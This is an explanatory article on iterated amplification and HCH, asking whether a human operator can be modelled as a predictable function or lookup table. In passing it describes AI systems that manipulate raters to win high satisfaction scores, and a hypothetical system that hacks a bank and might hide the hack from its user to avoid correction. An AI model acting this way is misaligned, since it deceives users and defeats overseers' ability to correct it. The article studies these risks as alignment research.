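# Can a human following a decomposition procedure be modelled as a predictable function in iterated amplification?

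## Iterated amplification and what the human does in it

Iterated amplification is a proposed way of training an AI system to do work that no single person could do or check. A person splits a hard question into easier ones, gives those to the AI system and combines the replies into an answer. The system then learns to give that answer directly, which makes it a better helper for harder questions. Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher who worked on the method's first experiments at OpenAI, developed the idea in online posts from 2016 on.

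Some arguments that iterated amplification would be safe depend on the assumption that the designers know in advance how the person will split each question and combine the replies, well enough to replace the person with a fixed rule and lose nothing. Christiano and two other AI safety writers, William Saunders and Wei Dai, debated this assumption in the years up to 2019, and the question is still open.

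The operator, written H, is the person (the "overseer" in many sources), and the assistant, written X, is the AI model that helps them. Decomposition means splitting a question into subquestions whose answers can be combined to answer the original question.

### Tasks that nobody can demonstrate or judge

To train a machine-learning system on a task, developers need a way to score its attempts. In Go, a program can do the scoring. For labelling images or driving, a person can show the system what to do or rate what it did. *Supervising strong learners by amplifying weak experts* (Christiano, Shlegeris and Amodei, 2018) addresses the remaining tasks, which it calls "beyond human scale", such as setting economic policy or managing the security of a large computer network. One person can neither do these tasks nor take in enough of what the system observes to judge its work. Developers could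 wait for results instead, but that is slow. For a public transit design, each data point takes about ten years.

Developers tend instead to pick a stand-in they can measure. Users' reported satisfaction, for example, might track long-term benefit to society fairly well until someone trains a strong system to maximise it. The system may then learn to keep up false appearances or manipulate people into giving high ratings.

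OpenAI's *Learning complex goals with iterated amplification* (2018), by Christiano and Dario Amodei, makes two assumptions about the human who provides the training signal. The first is that the human can break a task into parts even if they can't do the whole task. For example, someone who could not defend a whole network can still say that the job includes considering attacks on the servers, attacks on the routers, and how the two might interact. The second is that the human can do very small instances of the task unaided, such as deciding whether one line of a log file looks suspicious. If both assumptions hold, developers can build a training signal for the large task from human judgments on small ones.

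### One round of training

A round goes as follows.

1. The designers draw a question Q from a pool of training questions and give it to H.
2. H writes a subquestion Q₁ that would help with Q. X returns an answer A₁, and H reads it.
3. H writes another subquestion in the light of that answer, and carries on until there have been k subquestions, where k is a number that the designers fix beforehand.
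4. H writes the final answer A.

The record of the round is the sequence (Q, Q₁, A₁, …, Qₖ, Aₖ, A). Christiano and colleagues write Amplifyᴴ(X) for the composite of H and the copies of X that H consults. They then train X on the pair (Q, A) alone. The subquestions drop out at this point: X learns to go from question to answer in one step, and may get there by a quite different route from the one H took. (To spare the person's time, the scheme also includes a second model that imitates H's own moves and generates the training pairs. In the 2018 experiments a hand-written program played the part of H, so no person took part at all.)

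The next round uses the improved X. At the start X answers at random, so H can answer only what H could have answered alone. X learns to copy those simple answers. H can then use X for simple questions and answer slightly harder ones, which X learns in turn. H with X stays a little ahead of X alone, and X keeps learning from the composite's answers. Even a small lead is enough. If ten copies of X working together under H do only 10 per cent better than one copy, X can still learn from the composite.

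H implicitly defines a good answer by choosing subquestions and weighing the replies, since the loop has no answer key. The weighing involves values as well as facts. Someone comparing two transit designs, for example, has to decide how to weigh cost against reliability and which risks are acceptable. The hope is that X learns these judgments along with the skill. H's habits therefore serve as both the method of working and the definition of the goal.

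### The limit of the process: HCH

If training worked perfectly, X would first answer as H does alone. After the next round, it would answer as H does with helpers who each answer as H does alone, and each further round would add another level of helpers. A node is one act of answering by one operator. With three subquestions to a question and ten levels below the top, the tree that X imitates has 1 + 3 + 9 + … + 3¹⁰ = 88,573 nodes. This is what Christiano and colleagues mean by approximating "an exponentially large team of copies of H".

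Let the levels continue without end and the result is what Christiano named HCH, short for "Humans Consulting HCH". It is H answering a question with access to a machine, where the machine answers every question exactly as H would with access to that same machine. In the notation above,

HCH = Amplifyᴴ(HCH),

so that amplifying it once more changes nothing. Hubinger (2020), in *An overview of 11 proposals for building safe advanced AI*, points out that training arrives there only with a perfect predictor over all possible inputs, which would take infinite data, an infinitely large model and infinite training time. Nobody will build HCH. It is useful because it cuts the safety problem in two: whether HCH itself would give answers its users could accept, and whether a real, finitely trained X stays close enough to HCH. The assumption about a predictable operator bears mainly on whether HCH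 is acceptable.

### A small tree worked by hand

Christiano's *Universality and Security Amplification* uses the question "was [a] a cause of the Great Depression?", with the subquestion "when did [a] happen?", where [a] stands for any event. In the table, [a] is the Smoot–Hawley Tariff Act, an American law that raised import duties. The other subquestions and all the answers were added here for illustration.

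| Operator | Question the operator sees | Subquestions the operator writes → replies | Answer the operator writes |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Was the Smoot–Hawley Tariff Act a cause of the Great Depression? | When did the Smoot–Hawley Tariff Act happen? → June 1930. When did the Great Depression begin? → 1929. Did the Smoot–Hawley Tariff Act make the Great Depression worse? → Probably somewhat, by shrinking trade. | It did not start the Depression, but it probably made it somewhat worse. |
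| 2 | When did the Smoot–Hawley Tariff Act happen? | None | June 1930. |
| 3 | When did the Great Depression begin? | None | 1929. |
| 4 | Did the Smoot–Hawley Tariff Act make the Great Depression worse? | Did other countries raise tariffs in reply to the Smoot–Hawley Tariff Act? → Yes, Canada among them. | Probably somewhat, by shrinking trade. |
| 5 | Did other countries raise tariffs in reply to the Smoot–Hawley Tariff Act? | None | Yes, Canada among them. |

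Each operator works from one row. Operator 2 supplies a date without knowing why anyone wants it. Operator 1 never hears about Canada and has to largely trust the answer "probably somewhat". In HCH, all five are the same person. In actual training, a person fills in only the top row in each round, and X supplies the replies.

Operator 1 assumed, without saying so, that an event can count as a cause of the Depression if it came after the start and made things worse. The answer at the top depends on that choice. Another person, or the same person on another day, might have read the two dates, written "No, it came afterwards" and stopped. Operators 4 and 5 would then never have received a question, and the tree would have returned nearly the opposite answer from the same facts.

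Christiano brought in the example for a different purpose, which was to argue that a subquestion can be simpler than the question it came from. He imagines generating questions at random by a mixture of strategies. Half the time, the strategy is to think of some question and then take a random subquestion that arises in answering it. Let μ(Q) be the probability that the process yields Q, and let the complexity of Q be k(Q) = −log μ(Q), so that rarer questions count as more complex. If every question has N subquestions, the probability of a subquestion Q′ is at least

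Σ μ(Qᵢ) / 2N,

where the sum runs over all the questions Qᵢ that could have given rise to Q′. It follows that Q′ is simpler than its parent Q whenever Q accounts for less than 1/(2N) of that total, or in plainer words, whenever one could not easily guess the parent from the subquestion. With N = 16 the subquestion has to throw away about five bits of information about its parent.

"When did [a] happen?" should do well on this measure, since it could have come from "was [a] a consequence of the Spanish flu?" or from many other questions. The case is weaker if the question names the tariff, because a reader who knows some history could make a fair guess at the parent question. Christiano writes that this measure cannot be the right definition and that he expects someone to find a better one.

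### High-bandwidth and low-bandwidth oversight

The amount of information an operator may look at matters a good deal. Saunders (2018), in *Understanding Iterated Distillation and Amplification*, identified and named two conceptions of the operator in discussions of Christiano's work.

In **high-bandwidth oversight**, the operator gets an input of any kind and has between 15 minutes and a day to deal with it. In that time, they may read as much of the input as they can, along with any answers to the subquestions. The main requirement is that the operator is trying to be helpful. The table above shows such operators.

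In **low-bandwidth oversight**, the operator may only process inputs from a finite set, including both the original question and replies to subquestions. Anything larger must be represented by a label, which the operator can pass along without seeing its contents. For example, Operator 1 would see "was [a] a cause of the Great Depression?" and would ask "when did [a] happen?". The reply might be another label, [b]. Operator 1 could then ask "is [b] earlier than the start of the Great Depression?", read "no", and continue without ever learning which event [a] was. Other operators do look inside the labels, a little at a time. For instance, they can read a number by asking whether it is zero and whether it is even or odd.

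The designers accept this awkward way of working for security. Some input, perhaps a clever and misleading argument, might make an operator stop cooperating, so the designers would like to check every input an operator can receive before relying on the system. Christiano felt fairly safe in assuming that 10⁸ questions would contain no such input, felt unsafe at 10³⁰, and did not know where in between the trouble would begin. Saunders notes that these figures correspond roughly to all two-word phrases and all seven-word phrases from a vocabulary of 10,000 words. If the set of inputs is finite, someone could also, in principle, write down H's response to each one and no longer need H.

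Saunders had been picturing high-bandwidth operators, and many of Christiano's posts read that way. He came to think that Christiano's approach depends on low-bandwidth operators, who see only a few words at a time. He warned readers against finding the method plausible because they imagine a thoughtful person working for an afternoon, and then counting Christiano's confidence in the low-bandwidth version as further support.

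### Why it matters whether the operator is predictable

The natural way to argue that a tree like this is safe is to work up from the bottom. If operators who ask no subquestions answer acceptably, and any operator whose helpers answer acceptably does so too, then the answer at the top is acceptable. Every node holds the same H, so the argument depends entirely on how one person responds to inputs. HCH consists entirely of humans, and Hubinger expresses the hope that, "since we can control what those humans do", it should be possible to ensure that they are the source of all the optimisation in the system. He grants that they might accidentally or deliberately carry out some harmful policy.

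Christiano calls an agent corrigible if it is disposed to help its user, be honest with them and leave them in control. He warns that a group can fail to be corrigible even when every member is. In his example, an operator asks "What does the user want?", receives a description of the user's values, and then asks "What behavior is best according to those values?" Each question looks innocent, but together they make the system optimise for an approximate model of the user, which might be wrong. To rule this out, the designers have to know which subquestions H will write, and they cannot predict those from H's good intentions alone.

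Scale makes the demand harder to meet. If H does something unforeseen once in 10,000 questions, the tree of 88,573 nodes contains about nine surprises for each top-level question. A wrong date near the bottom may do no harm, but an odd reading of the root question changes everything beneath it. H's inputs also shift during training, because H reads replies from X and X keeps changing. A record of what H did in early rounds therefore covers only some of what H will face later.

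Google DeepMind's current plans include iterated amplification but don give it a central role. Shah, Irpan and colleagues (2025), in *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security*, list it under "amplified oversight", their term for using AI systems to help people supervise AI systems, and note that the human must at first combine the answers. Jain, Bridgers and colleagues (2025), in *Human-AI Complementarity*, describe experimental results on amplified oversight as promising but mixed. Those results come from AI-written critiques and from debates between AI systems. Shah and colleagues also concede that people may be systematically biased even on fairly simple questions. If this proves a problem in practice, they suggest modelling how people deviate and correcting for it.

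## What it means to treat a person as a predictable function

A function gives exactly one output for each input. No person is strictly a function, but engineers often successfully use idealisations that are false. *Computing Machinery and Intelligence* (Turing, 1950) gives the example of a light switch, which moves continuously but can be treated as either on or off. Whether treating an operator as a function is equally harmless depends on how much of the person the simplification leaves out.

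*Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras, 2023) gives the example of a researcher reviewing the evidence on whether caffeine helps college students learn. One step is to judge whether a particular study contains a clear methodological flaw. Suppose the operator H receives this question and a summary of the study. Let x be everything H can see: the question, the summary, and any subquestions and replies so far. Let y be what H writes next, either another subquestion or a final answer.

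### Four models of the operator

In the simplest model, H is a deterministic function:

y = f(x).

Whenever H sees this study, H asks, "Did the researchers randomly assign students to groups?" If the reply is "no", H always answers, "Yes, the study is flawed." A tree made entirely of such operators always gives the same answer to the same question.

A second model makes H a stochastic function:

y ~ P(· | x).

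H's output is now a random draw from a probability distribution that depends only on x. For a given x, H might ask about random assignment 70 per cent of the time, ask how many students dropped out 20 per cent of the time, and answer straight away 10 per cent of the time. The draws are independent, so H's earlier outputs don't affect later ones. A deterministic operator is the special case in which, for each x, one output has probability 1.

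The third model adds memory. Let sₜ be H's state of mind when task number t arrives. Then

yₜ ~ P(· | xₜ, sₜ) and sₜ₊₁ = u(sₜ, xₜ, yₜ, eₜ),

where u is the rule by which H's state changes and eₜ is whatever happens to H between tasks. If the last four studies all lacked random assignment, H will probably ask about it first in the fifth. The same study could get one first question at nine o'clock and another at noon, and the difference would have a cause.

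In the fourth model, H is a role that many people fill. Person i has their own distribution Pᵢ and handles a share wᵢ of the tasks. Over the whole pool, the outputs for x follow the mixture

P̄(y | x) = Σ wᵢ Pᵢ(y | x).

A statistician might ask about the sample size, and a teacher might ask whether the exam tested what the students had learned. A project that collects tens of thousands of decisions will probably need a pool of people like these, and each of them has a memory too.

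### When memory and differences between people drop out

The definition of HCH treats H as a deterministic or stochastic function of the input. To reason about real operators this way, designers need grounds for ignoring memory and differences between people.

People are interchangeable if Pᵢ is the same for everyone, in which case the mixture P̄ is P. It can also be enough for the designers to assign each task to a random person from the pool. Any single answer then behaves like a draw from P̄, but a set of answers may not behave like independent draws. Suppose half of the pool always counts a small sample as a clear flaw, the other half never does, and two nodes in a tree ask about the same small study. The two answers will contradict each other half the time if the designers pick a person separately for each node, but never if one person handles both. HCH resembles having one person handle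 both, because it has the same H at every node. An assistant that learns from the whole pool's answers would probably behave more like people picked separately.

To account for memory, the designers can either record everything from earlier tasks that affects H and include it in x, or make sure that H starts every task in the same state s₀, so that P(· | x, s₀) depends only on x. Either way, P must stay the same over time.

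The record of x also has to be complete, including the exact wording. *When Honesty is Not Enough in AI Debate* (Holland, Zhu and Xue, 2026) points out that the framing of truthful evidence can shape how a human overseer interprets it. An AI system arguing for a correct conclusion can still choose which true claims to present, how to phrase them and in what order. If X learns to phrase the same fact differently, H receives a new input.

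### Turing's human computer

When Turing's *On computable numbers, with an application to the Entscheidungsproblem* (1936) appeared, a "computer" was a person who did calculations. Turing wanted to show that a machine could do any calculation that such a person could. He imagined the person writing symbols in the squares of a long paper tape. The person's next move depends on the symbols in view and on their "state of mind". Turing assumed that the person can take in only a limited number of symbols at once and has a finite number of states of mind. He could then describe a machine that has one internal configuration for each state of mind and makes the same move as the person at every step.

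He also gives a version that doesn't refer to states of mind. The person does one step, writes a note on how to continue, then goes away and forgets the work. Later they come back, read the note, do one more step and write the next note. Because they have forgotten the earlier steps, the note and the tape together determine what happens next.

H's role in low-bandwidth oversight looks very similar to that of Turing's human computer, since H should need nothing beyond what is on the page, but Turing's human computer needs no insight. Turing later described the human computer as following fixed rules from a book, with "no authority to deviate from them in any detail". He called the book a convenient fiction, because real human computers remember what to do. To program a machine to do their work, a programmer has to ask them how they do it and turn the answer into a table of instructions.

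Asking H how they do a task works well for long division but may work badly for judging a study. In *Can corrigibility be learned safely?*, Wei Dai argues that people cannot access much of their own knowledge by introspection. A translator, for example, uses knowledge that they could not state as rules and can fully apply only when they see a whole sentence. Dai thinks the same is true of working out what a user means and keeping that user in control. If he is right, designers who ask H how they do such tasks will get very incomplete answers.

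Turing's argument therefore covers people who follow explicit rules, but it doesn't establish whether people can split questions well by following such rules. In the 2018 experiments, a program could stand in for H because the tasks were similar to applying a permutation of 64 numbers up to 64 times. Christiano and colleagues acknowledge that these experiments provide no evidence about whether people can decompose interesting real-world tasks.

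### Three claims that "predictable" can make

Someone who calls H predictable may mean that H gives the same output whenever the input is the same, that the designers can state the output beforehand, or that a trained model can forecast it. In Christiano and colleagues' scheme, that model is the human predictor H′, which imitates H. Each of these claims can be true when another is false, as the invented cases below illustrate.

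| What H does | Does the output recur? | Can the designers state it beforehand? | Can a trained model forecast it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Follows a written rule that a study without random assignment is flawed | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Rolls a die to choose which of six studies to read first | No | Only the odds | Only the odds |
| Is always harsher on studies with industry funding, though nobody has noticed | Yes | No | Yes, with enough records |
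| Becomes stricter as the day goes on, though nobody has noticed | No | No | Yes, if the records include the time |
| Looks up the nth digit of π for study number n, and checks the statistics if the digit is even | Yes | Yes | Probably not from the choices alone |

The die's distribution is perfectly predictable, but nobody can predict a single roll better than that distribution allows. The operator who becomes stricter would look consistent if the designers added the time of day to x, so whether an output "recurs" depends partly on what they count as the input. The π example adapts a remark by Turing, who noted that we cannot normally tell by observing a machine whether it has a random element, since choices based on the digits of π would have a similar effect. So even if H′ forecasts H badly, H may still be following a regular rule.

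The hidden habit about industry funding is the most troubling case for safety. H is completely consistent, H′ would copy the habit faithfully and X would learn it, yet no designer chose or checked it. A high score for self-consistency (how often the same person gives the same output to the same input a second time) would not reveal it.

### An exact output or an acceptable one

Designers may not need to know which of many sentences H will write. "Was the assignment random?" and "How did the researchers form the groups?" would both do. For each input x, let G(x) be the set of outputs that would be acceptable. The designers could then settle for

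P(y ∈ G(x)) ≥ 1 − ε for every x,

where ε is a small allowance for failure.

The bottom-up argument for the safety of a tree needs only this weaker condition, since it does not depend on the exact words. If each of N nodes fails with probability at most ε, the chance of any failure in the tree is at most Nε, even if failures tend to coincide. But to keep this bound below 1 per cent in the earlier tree of 88,573 nodes, ε has to be about one in nine million.

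Exact prediction would let the designers read H's output in advance and compare it with G(x). It would not make H safe by itself, since the designers might correctly predict that H will write a harmful sentence.

How demanding this is depends on what G(x) leaves out. In the discussion under *Can corrigibility be learned safely?*, Dai imagines a user who asks an AI system to make some money. The system hacks into a bank without being caught, unaware that the user would think this wrong. One commenter replies that this is a failure of competence, and that it would be incorrigible if the system had hidden the hack because it knew the user would otherwise correct it. Another wants a worst-case guarantee about what the system is trying to do, but only good average performance in how well it does it. Christiano hopes for a core of reasoning that becomes more competent as it is amplified, without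 doing any incorrigible optimisation.

If only incorrigible outputs count as failures, H can make many ordinary mistakes without using up the allowance, but G(x) becomes harder to write down. Christiano warns against asking which behaviour is best according to the user's values. He recommends that operators describe those values as their best guess and ask what they should do given that guess, which leaves room to find out more from the user. The two questions look almost the same, but only the second belongs in G(x). Christiano adds that he does not know exactly what the operator should do to be corrigible. Designers in that position can recognise some clear violations, but they can't test every output against G(x).

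### Human judgement as an oracle

Brown-Cohen and colleagues develop a detailed mathematical model of stochastic human judgement for debate, a method in which two AI systems argue for opposite answers before a verifier with much less time and computing power. They represent human judgement as an oracle, a black box that answers any question in a single step. A deterministic oracle is a function O that assigns 0 or 1 ("no" or "yes") to each question z. A stochastic oracle draws each reply independently at random, with a fixed probability P[O(z) = 1] for each z. The AI systems debate the result of following a plan M, such as the caffeine review, which calls on the oracle wherever it needs a human judgement.

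If the oracle is deterministic, the verifier needs very little human help. The first AI system, A, writes out every step of the plan. The second, B, points to a step that it claims is wrong, and the verifier checks only that one. If the oracle is stochastic, a single reply proves little, so the two systems argue about probabilities instead:

1. At each step, A states the probability p̂ that the next bit in the record of the computation is 1. It might put the chance that a person would call the caffeine study flawed at ¾.
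2. A and B jointly generate a random number between 0 and 1, in such a way that neither can rig it alone. The bit becomes 1 if the number is no greater than p̂.
3. B may stop the debate at any step and challenge p̂.
4. If B does so, the verifier puts the question to human raters many times. A wins if the share who say "yes" is close enough to p̂, and B wins otherwise. If B never objects, the last bit is the answer.

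A figure of ¾ could mean that every rater's answer varies, or that three-quarters of the raters always give one answer and the rest always give the other. The difference doesn't affect the protocol as long as the verifier picks a rater afresh for each query.

Brown-Cohen and colleagues prove that the honest side wins with probability at least 3/5, even against an opponent with unlimited computing power. Repeating the debate and taking the majority result raises that probability. Independence is the hardest of the proof's assumptions to meet with real people. Holland and colleagues, restating the model, specify that replies must be independent even when the question is the same. The verifier takes 192d² ln 100 samples, where d is 150K rounded up and K measures how sensitive the plan is. With K = 1, that is about 20 million judgements of one question. The constants in the proof are probably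 far larger than necessary, but one person could not give even a hundred independent judgements of the same study, because they would remember the first.

To define K, let p(O) be the probability that the plan outputs 1 when it uses oracle O. The plan is K-Lipschitz if, for every other oracle O′,

|p(O) − p(O′)| < K · max |P[O(z) = 1] − P[O′(z) = 1]|,

where the maximum is over all questions z and the condition holds for every input to the plan. Small differences in human judgement can then change the result by at most K times as much. Suppose a plan outputs "yes" only if 1,000 judgements in a row are "yes". If each is certain, so is the result. Lower each probability to 0.999 and the result is "yes" only about 37 per cent of the time, so K must be more than 600. Since the number of human judgements grows with K², debate saves effort only when K is well below the square root of the number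 of steps, which here is about 32.

The plan must also give the right answer with probability above ⅔ when someone follows it faithfully. A and B need access to the oracle themselves, which in practice means they can predict what people would say. Brown-Cohen and colleagues concede that this may overestimate what the AI systems can do. The theorem therefore assumes that a trained model can predict human judgement, but not that the designers know beforehand what anyone will say.

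The oracle also defines what counts as correct. If most raters share a mistaken view of what makes a study flawed, an honest debate will reproduce that mistake. Brown-Cohen and colleagues leave open whether their results extend to an oracle that is wrong on some questions. Later theoretical work on debate often uses a simpler oracle. Both *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (2025) and *How to Have a Sensitive Debate* (2026) represent human judgement as one fixed bit per question.

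Zhang, Foster and Sedoc (2026), in *Human–LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof*, allow for human error. A person questions an AI system's claim through a series of small checks, such as looking for clashes in a conference schedule, and may get any of them wrong. The proofs require bounds on how often a check lets a false claim pass and how often the person makes a mistake, but they do not assume that the rounds are independent. The probability that a true claim passes is at least the product of the probabilities that each round goes right. If the AI system always answers adequately and the person does each check correctly 99 per cent of the time, a true claim has at least about a 60 per cent chance of passing 50 checks. This approach requires a limit on how often the person is wrong, not a prediction of their exact output. That limit has to come from evidence about people, but Zhang and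 colleagues used a second AI system as the checker in their simulations.

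## Replacing the human with a lookup table

The most direct way to learn what an operator will do is to ask them about every case beforehand. This is impossible for a high-bandwidth operator, because nobody can list everything a person might read in an afternoon. But a low-bandwidth operator only sees inputs from a finite set. In *Understanding Iterated Distillation and Amplification*, Saunders points out that designers could record what H does with each of those inputs and use the record in place of H.

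### The argument

The argument runs in four steps.

1. H only sees inputs from a finite set D. As before, each input x includes everything that H can see at the moment of acting.
2. The designers show H every x in D and write down the output. If H's behaviour is partly random, they show each x several times and record how often each output appears.
3. These records form a table T. If H is a deterministic function f, then T(x) = f(x). If H is stochastic, T(x) holds an estimate of the distribution P(· | x).
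4. At every node, the designers install a program that looks up T(x) and returns the recorded output, or draws one at random in the recorded proportions. The tree then behaves as it would with H.

Saunders infers from this that anyone who doubts a tree of lookup tables could do some task should doubt equally that a tree of low-bandwidth operators could do it. This holds even if nobody fills in the table, as long as there is such a table to fill in. The inference is a useful check on intuition because the tree can use only as much human common sense as fits in T. Saunders also notes that if high-bandwidth operators can't do a task, low-bandwidth ones can't either. Experiments in which people read freely could therefore show that the low-bandwidth version fails, but couldn't by themselves show that it works.

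The tree can compute more than the term "lookup table" suggests. Ought was a non-profit that studied how people could solve large problems through many short contributions. Its *A taxonomy of approaches to capability amplification* observes that operators who can ask subquestions and pass on labels can carry out any computation. Each operator could perform one step of a universal Turing machine, which can run any program, and would only need to see the current square of the tape.

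So a tree of tables can run any program. It is much less clear that the entries would lead the tree to a good program for a question nobody anticipated when filling in the table, because H can no longer work out a new approach when the question comes up. Saunders lists several things the designers would have to settle first, including how to split tasks into tiny pieces effectively and corrigibly, what "corrigible" means precisely, and how to approach philosophical questions that people haven't answered. He thinks a high-bandwidth operator could settle at least some of these while working.

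### Meta-execution

A novel or a list of a million numbers is too large to be one of a small finite set of inputs. Christiano handles such inputs with meta-execution, in which low-bandwidth operators pass along labels without reading what the labels point to. A label can point to another operator or to a short message, which may contain further labels.

Ought describes how this would work for a request that begins "Read this book".

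1. The system doesn't show H the request. It puts the request behind a label and asks H, "What action should we take in context #1?"
2. H can open the label, which reveals one layer of the contents: a question that starts with word #2 and continues with words #3.
3. H can open #2 in turn and find a word that starts with letter #4, and so on down to the single letter "R". H can also send #2 unopened to another operator with a question about it.
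4. That operator works in the same way and sends back a reply, which may contain labels of its own.
5. When H has settled on an action, the system carries it out.

Operators can read any object through this small window if they take it in small enough pieces. To read a number below a million, for example, an operator can ask whether it is even or odd, then ask another operator for half the number, rounded down, and repeat. After at most 20 rounds they have every binary digit, and each reply they looked at was one of two words. Christiano suggests that operators could do all their reading through yes/no questions. If a reply is neither "yes" nor "no", the operator asks again, which keeps stray inputs out of D.

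Labels also make the table much shorter. An operator who hasn't opened a label can't respond to what is behind it, so one entry covers all possible contents. Ought's example is finding the length of a list. H first asks "Is #1 empty?" If the reply is "yes", H answers 0. If the reply is "no", H asks for the rest of the list, asks for its length and adds 1. Records of these two cases are enough to cover the high-level steps for a list of any length.

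Christiano gives an example budget of 10⁹ operations for meta-execution, where looking at a message or asking another operator a question uses one operation. A request that used the whole budget would take ten times as many human actions as filling in a table of 10⁸ entries once. Meta-execution with people at every node is therefore a thought experiment, whereas a table of that size would reduce the human work from the first such request.

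A table also suits the scheme better than a person does, because Christiano assumes that the system can copy an agent and return to an earlier copy. If agent A answers a question, there are now two agents: A, who has never seen the question, and A′, who remembers it. The system can consult either one later. Nobody can copy H or return H to an earlier state, but this is easy with a table because it has no memory and each entry depends only on the history the program looks up.

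Christiano hoped that meta-execution would make the group harder to corrupt than any of its members. He later added a note that meta-execution clearly can't do this on its own, though he still found the basic approach plausible.

### How large the table would be

Christiano considers a careful operator fairly safe with 10⁸ inputs and unsafe with 10³⁰, and these figures are the natural guide to the size of D. His figures concern how many questions, sampled at random with probability μ(Q) for each question Q, it would take to find one that makes an operator stop cooperating. Saunders uses them slightly differently, as sizes of an input set.

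The designers could get from Christiano's version to a set by admitting only questions with a probability of 10⁻⁸ or more. There are at most 10⁸ of these, because probabilities add up to 1. But a set of 10⁸ inputs chosen in some other way, such as every two-word phrase, may consist mostly of inputs that Christiano's random process would almost never produce, and his confidence doesn't cover those. Testing 10⁸ random questions also wouldn't check every question in a set of that size, because a question with a probability of exactly 10⁻⁸ has about a 37 per cent chance of never coming up.

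Saunders gives rough equivalents for the two sizes:

| Kind of input | About 10⁸ possibilities | About 10³⁰ possibilities |
|---|---|---|
| Typical English text | 10 words | 38 words |
| Any phrase from a vocabulary of 10,000 words | 2 words | 7 words |
| Any string of lower-case letters | 5 letters | 20 letters |
| Any image in 16 shades of grey | 6 pixels | 24 pixels |

The figures for typical English allow more words than the others because they count only likely text, at about 2.6 bits per word. A vocabulary of 10,000 words yields 10⁴⁰ strings of ten words, and a table with 10⁸ entries would omit almost all of them. Designers who rely on the "ten words" figure need a filter that rejects unusual wording, which an adversary would be likely to use.

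To estimate the cost of filling in the table, one can borrow a rate from Christiano. He supposes that a person who generates one test question every 30 seconds for 40 hours a week would produce about 200,000 a year. If H could also deal with inputs at that speed, then:

- 10⁸ entries would take 10⁸ / 200,000 = 500 person-years;
- 10³⁰ entries would take 10³⁰ / 200,000 = 5 × 10²⁴ person-years, or over 600 trillion years of work for all eight billion people alive.

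A large company could build a table at the lower figure, since 100 people could finish it in five years. But thirty seconds per input is very little time, and at the 15 minutes that Ought usually allows an operator, the same table would take 15,000 person-years. Asking about each input ten times, to see how much H's answers vary, would multiply either figure by ten.

All of this treats an input as a single message, but H's output depends on the whole exchange so far. Suppose that each message can take S values and that H has received k replies to subquestions. The question and the replies can then form up to

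S × Sᵏ = Sᵏ⁺¹

different cases. H's own subquestions add nothing to the count as long as H is deterministic, because the question and the earlier replies already determine them. With S = 100 and k = 3, there are 100⁴ = 10⁸ cases. A hundred possible messages is a tiny language, and three subquestions with replies in that language already use up the whole allowance. (The earlier stages of the exchange need entries too, but they add only about 1 per cent.) If every message could take 10⁸ values, then three replies would bring the total to 10³², a hundred times the size that Christiano considers unsafe.

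The table argument therefore needs a limit that applies to everything in view, not just to each message. Saunders describes the finite set as covering both the original question and the results of subquestions, which a reader could easily take as a limit on each message. Designers can make room for more opening questions by restricting replies. With up to ten yes/no replies, each opening question needs 1 + 2 + 4 + … + 2¹⁰ = 2,047 entries to cover every stage of every possible exchange, so 10⁸ entries would allow about 49,000 opening questions. Designers can also have H pass replies on unread, or have one operator leave a short note for the next, as Turing's human computer did.

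People who have tried to work in small pieces have used much larger inputs. Ought's *2018 12 31 progress update* (2018) suggests limiting future experiments to 400 characters in and out of each workspace, the page on which one operator deals with one question. That is about 70 English words, nearly twice the length that Saunders equates with 10³⁰ possibilities. Nobody could enumerate such inputs, so any results under that limit would come from operators whom no lookup table could replace in practice.

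### Whether the record can stand in for the person

Suppose that the designers can afford the table. It still might not contain what H would have done.

D may be incomplete. Ought wants to limit the visible part of a workspace to a fixed finite size so that the operator's behaviour counts as finite, but the visible workspace is only part of what affects H. In one of Ought's simplest schemes, H is also told how many further calls the system may make. If that number can be anything up to 1,000, the table has to be up to 1,000 times as long. If the designers hide the number, H can't pace the work. H's knowledge of the world also matters. Someone who reads "Is this treaty still in force?" will answer according to the news, whereas a table keeps giving the answer from the day of the recording.

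H's memory is a problem during the recording itself. Someone who fills in 200,000 entries a year will come to each one having just seen hundreds of similar cases, some nearly identical, and a borderline study may look better after a run of bad ones. In the notation used earlier, the designers want P(· | x, s₀), where s₀ is the state of mind in which H starts every task, but they observe P(· | x, sₜ), where sₜ is H's state at the time. Shuffling the order prevents one input from always following another, but H still never returns to s₀. Most two-word phrases are also nonsense, and a person who spends the day on nonsense may stop paying attention in a way they wouldn't with real questions.

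Exchanges that start in the same way and then diverge are particularly hard to record in the table. Suppose H asks whether a study assigned students to groups at random. The table needs entries for what H does next if the reply is "yes" and if it is "no". To record both, the designers would have to show H one reply, return H to the state they were in before seeing it, and show the other. People can't be reset like this. As Ought puts it, "Humans are not functional data structures". Ought's solution is to give the later stages to different people, accept the loss of whatever the earlier person had in mind, and rely on the page to put the new person in a roughly comparable state. Ought thinks the loss is probably acceptable if people can leave notes, but each possible note is another input, so the table grows again.

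A single person can't produce the table, because 500 person-years is more than twelve working lives of 40 years each. HCH has the same H at every node, but a table of 10⁸ entries would come from a pool of people, and two neighbouring entries could reflect quite different views of what makes a study flawed. The same input would always get the same output, but nobody would have chosen the overall pattern of outputs, and it wouldn't match the behaviour of any member of the pool.

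A fixed table also changes the effect of mistakes. If H slips once in a thousand cases, the slip normally affects one node, and a second try will probably go better. If the designers record that slip as the only output, it recurs whenever the input does. But they can also find it and correct it permanently, which they can't do with a person. Instead of copying H's variability, they could choose one checked output for each input, and then there would be no need to ask ten times. The table would then no longer match H, because asking again would always return the same output.

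These difficulties weaken the claim that the table reproduces H more than the case for using a table. The bottom-up safety argument only requires that T(x) fall in the acceptable set G(x) for every x, regardless of who produced it. The designers could also spend far longer on an entry than an operator could during real work. At an hour each, 10⁸ entries would take 60,000 person-years, so the designers would presumably save this effort for difficult cases or handle whole families of inputs at once. But a table made this way is a new operator, and we can infer little about how well it would do from evidence that people are good at splitting questions.

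### Filling in the table as questions arrive

Designers can avoid listing D in advance by recording each of H's outputs as the system runs. Before consulting H, the system checks whether H has already dealt with that input and, if so, reuses the output. Programmers call this memoisation or caching.

Derek Elkins wrote a version called Affable for Ought. It works as an interpreter for a simple programming language in which people supply the code one action at a time, and it can export the saved actions as fairly readable code. Elkins tested it on the lambda calculus, a minimal formal language that can express any computation. He answered the question "What does [expression] evaluate to?" for two small expressions, splitting the work into subquestions and reading only what he needed. Affable could then use the saved actions to evaluate every other expression automatically, including exponentiation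 and expressions that loop forever. He confirmed this by reading the saved actions as code.

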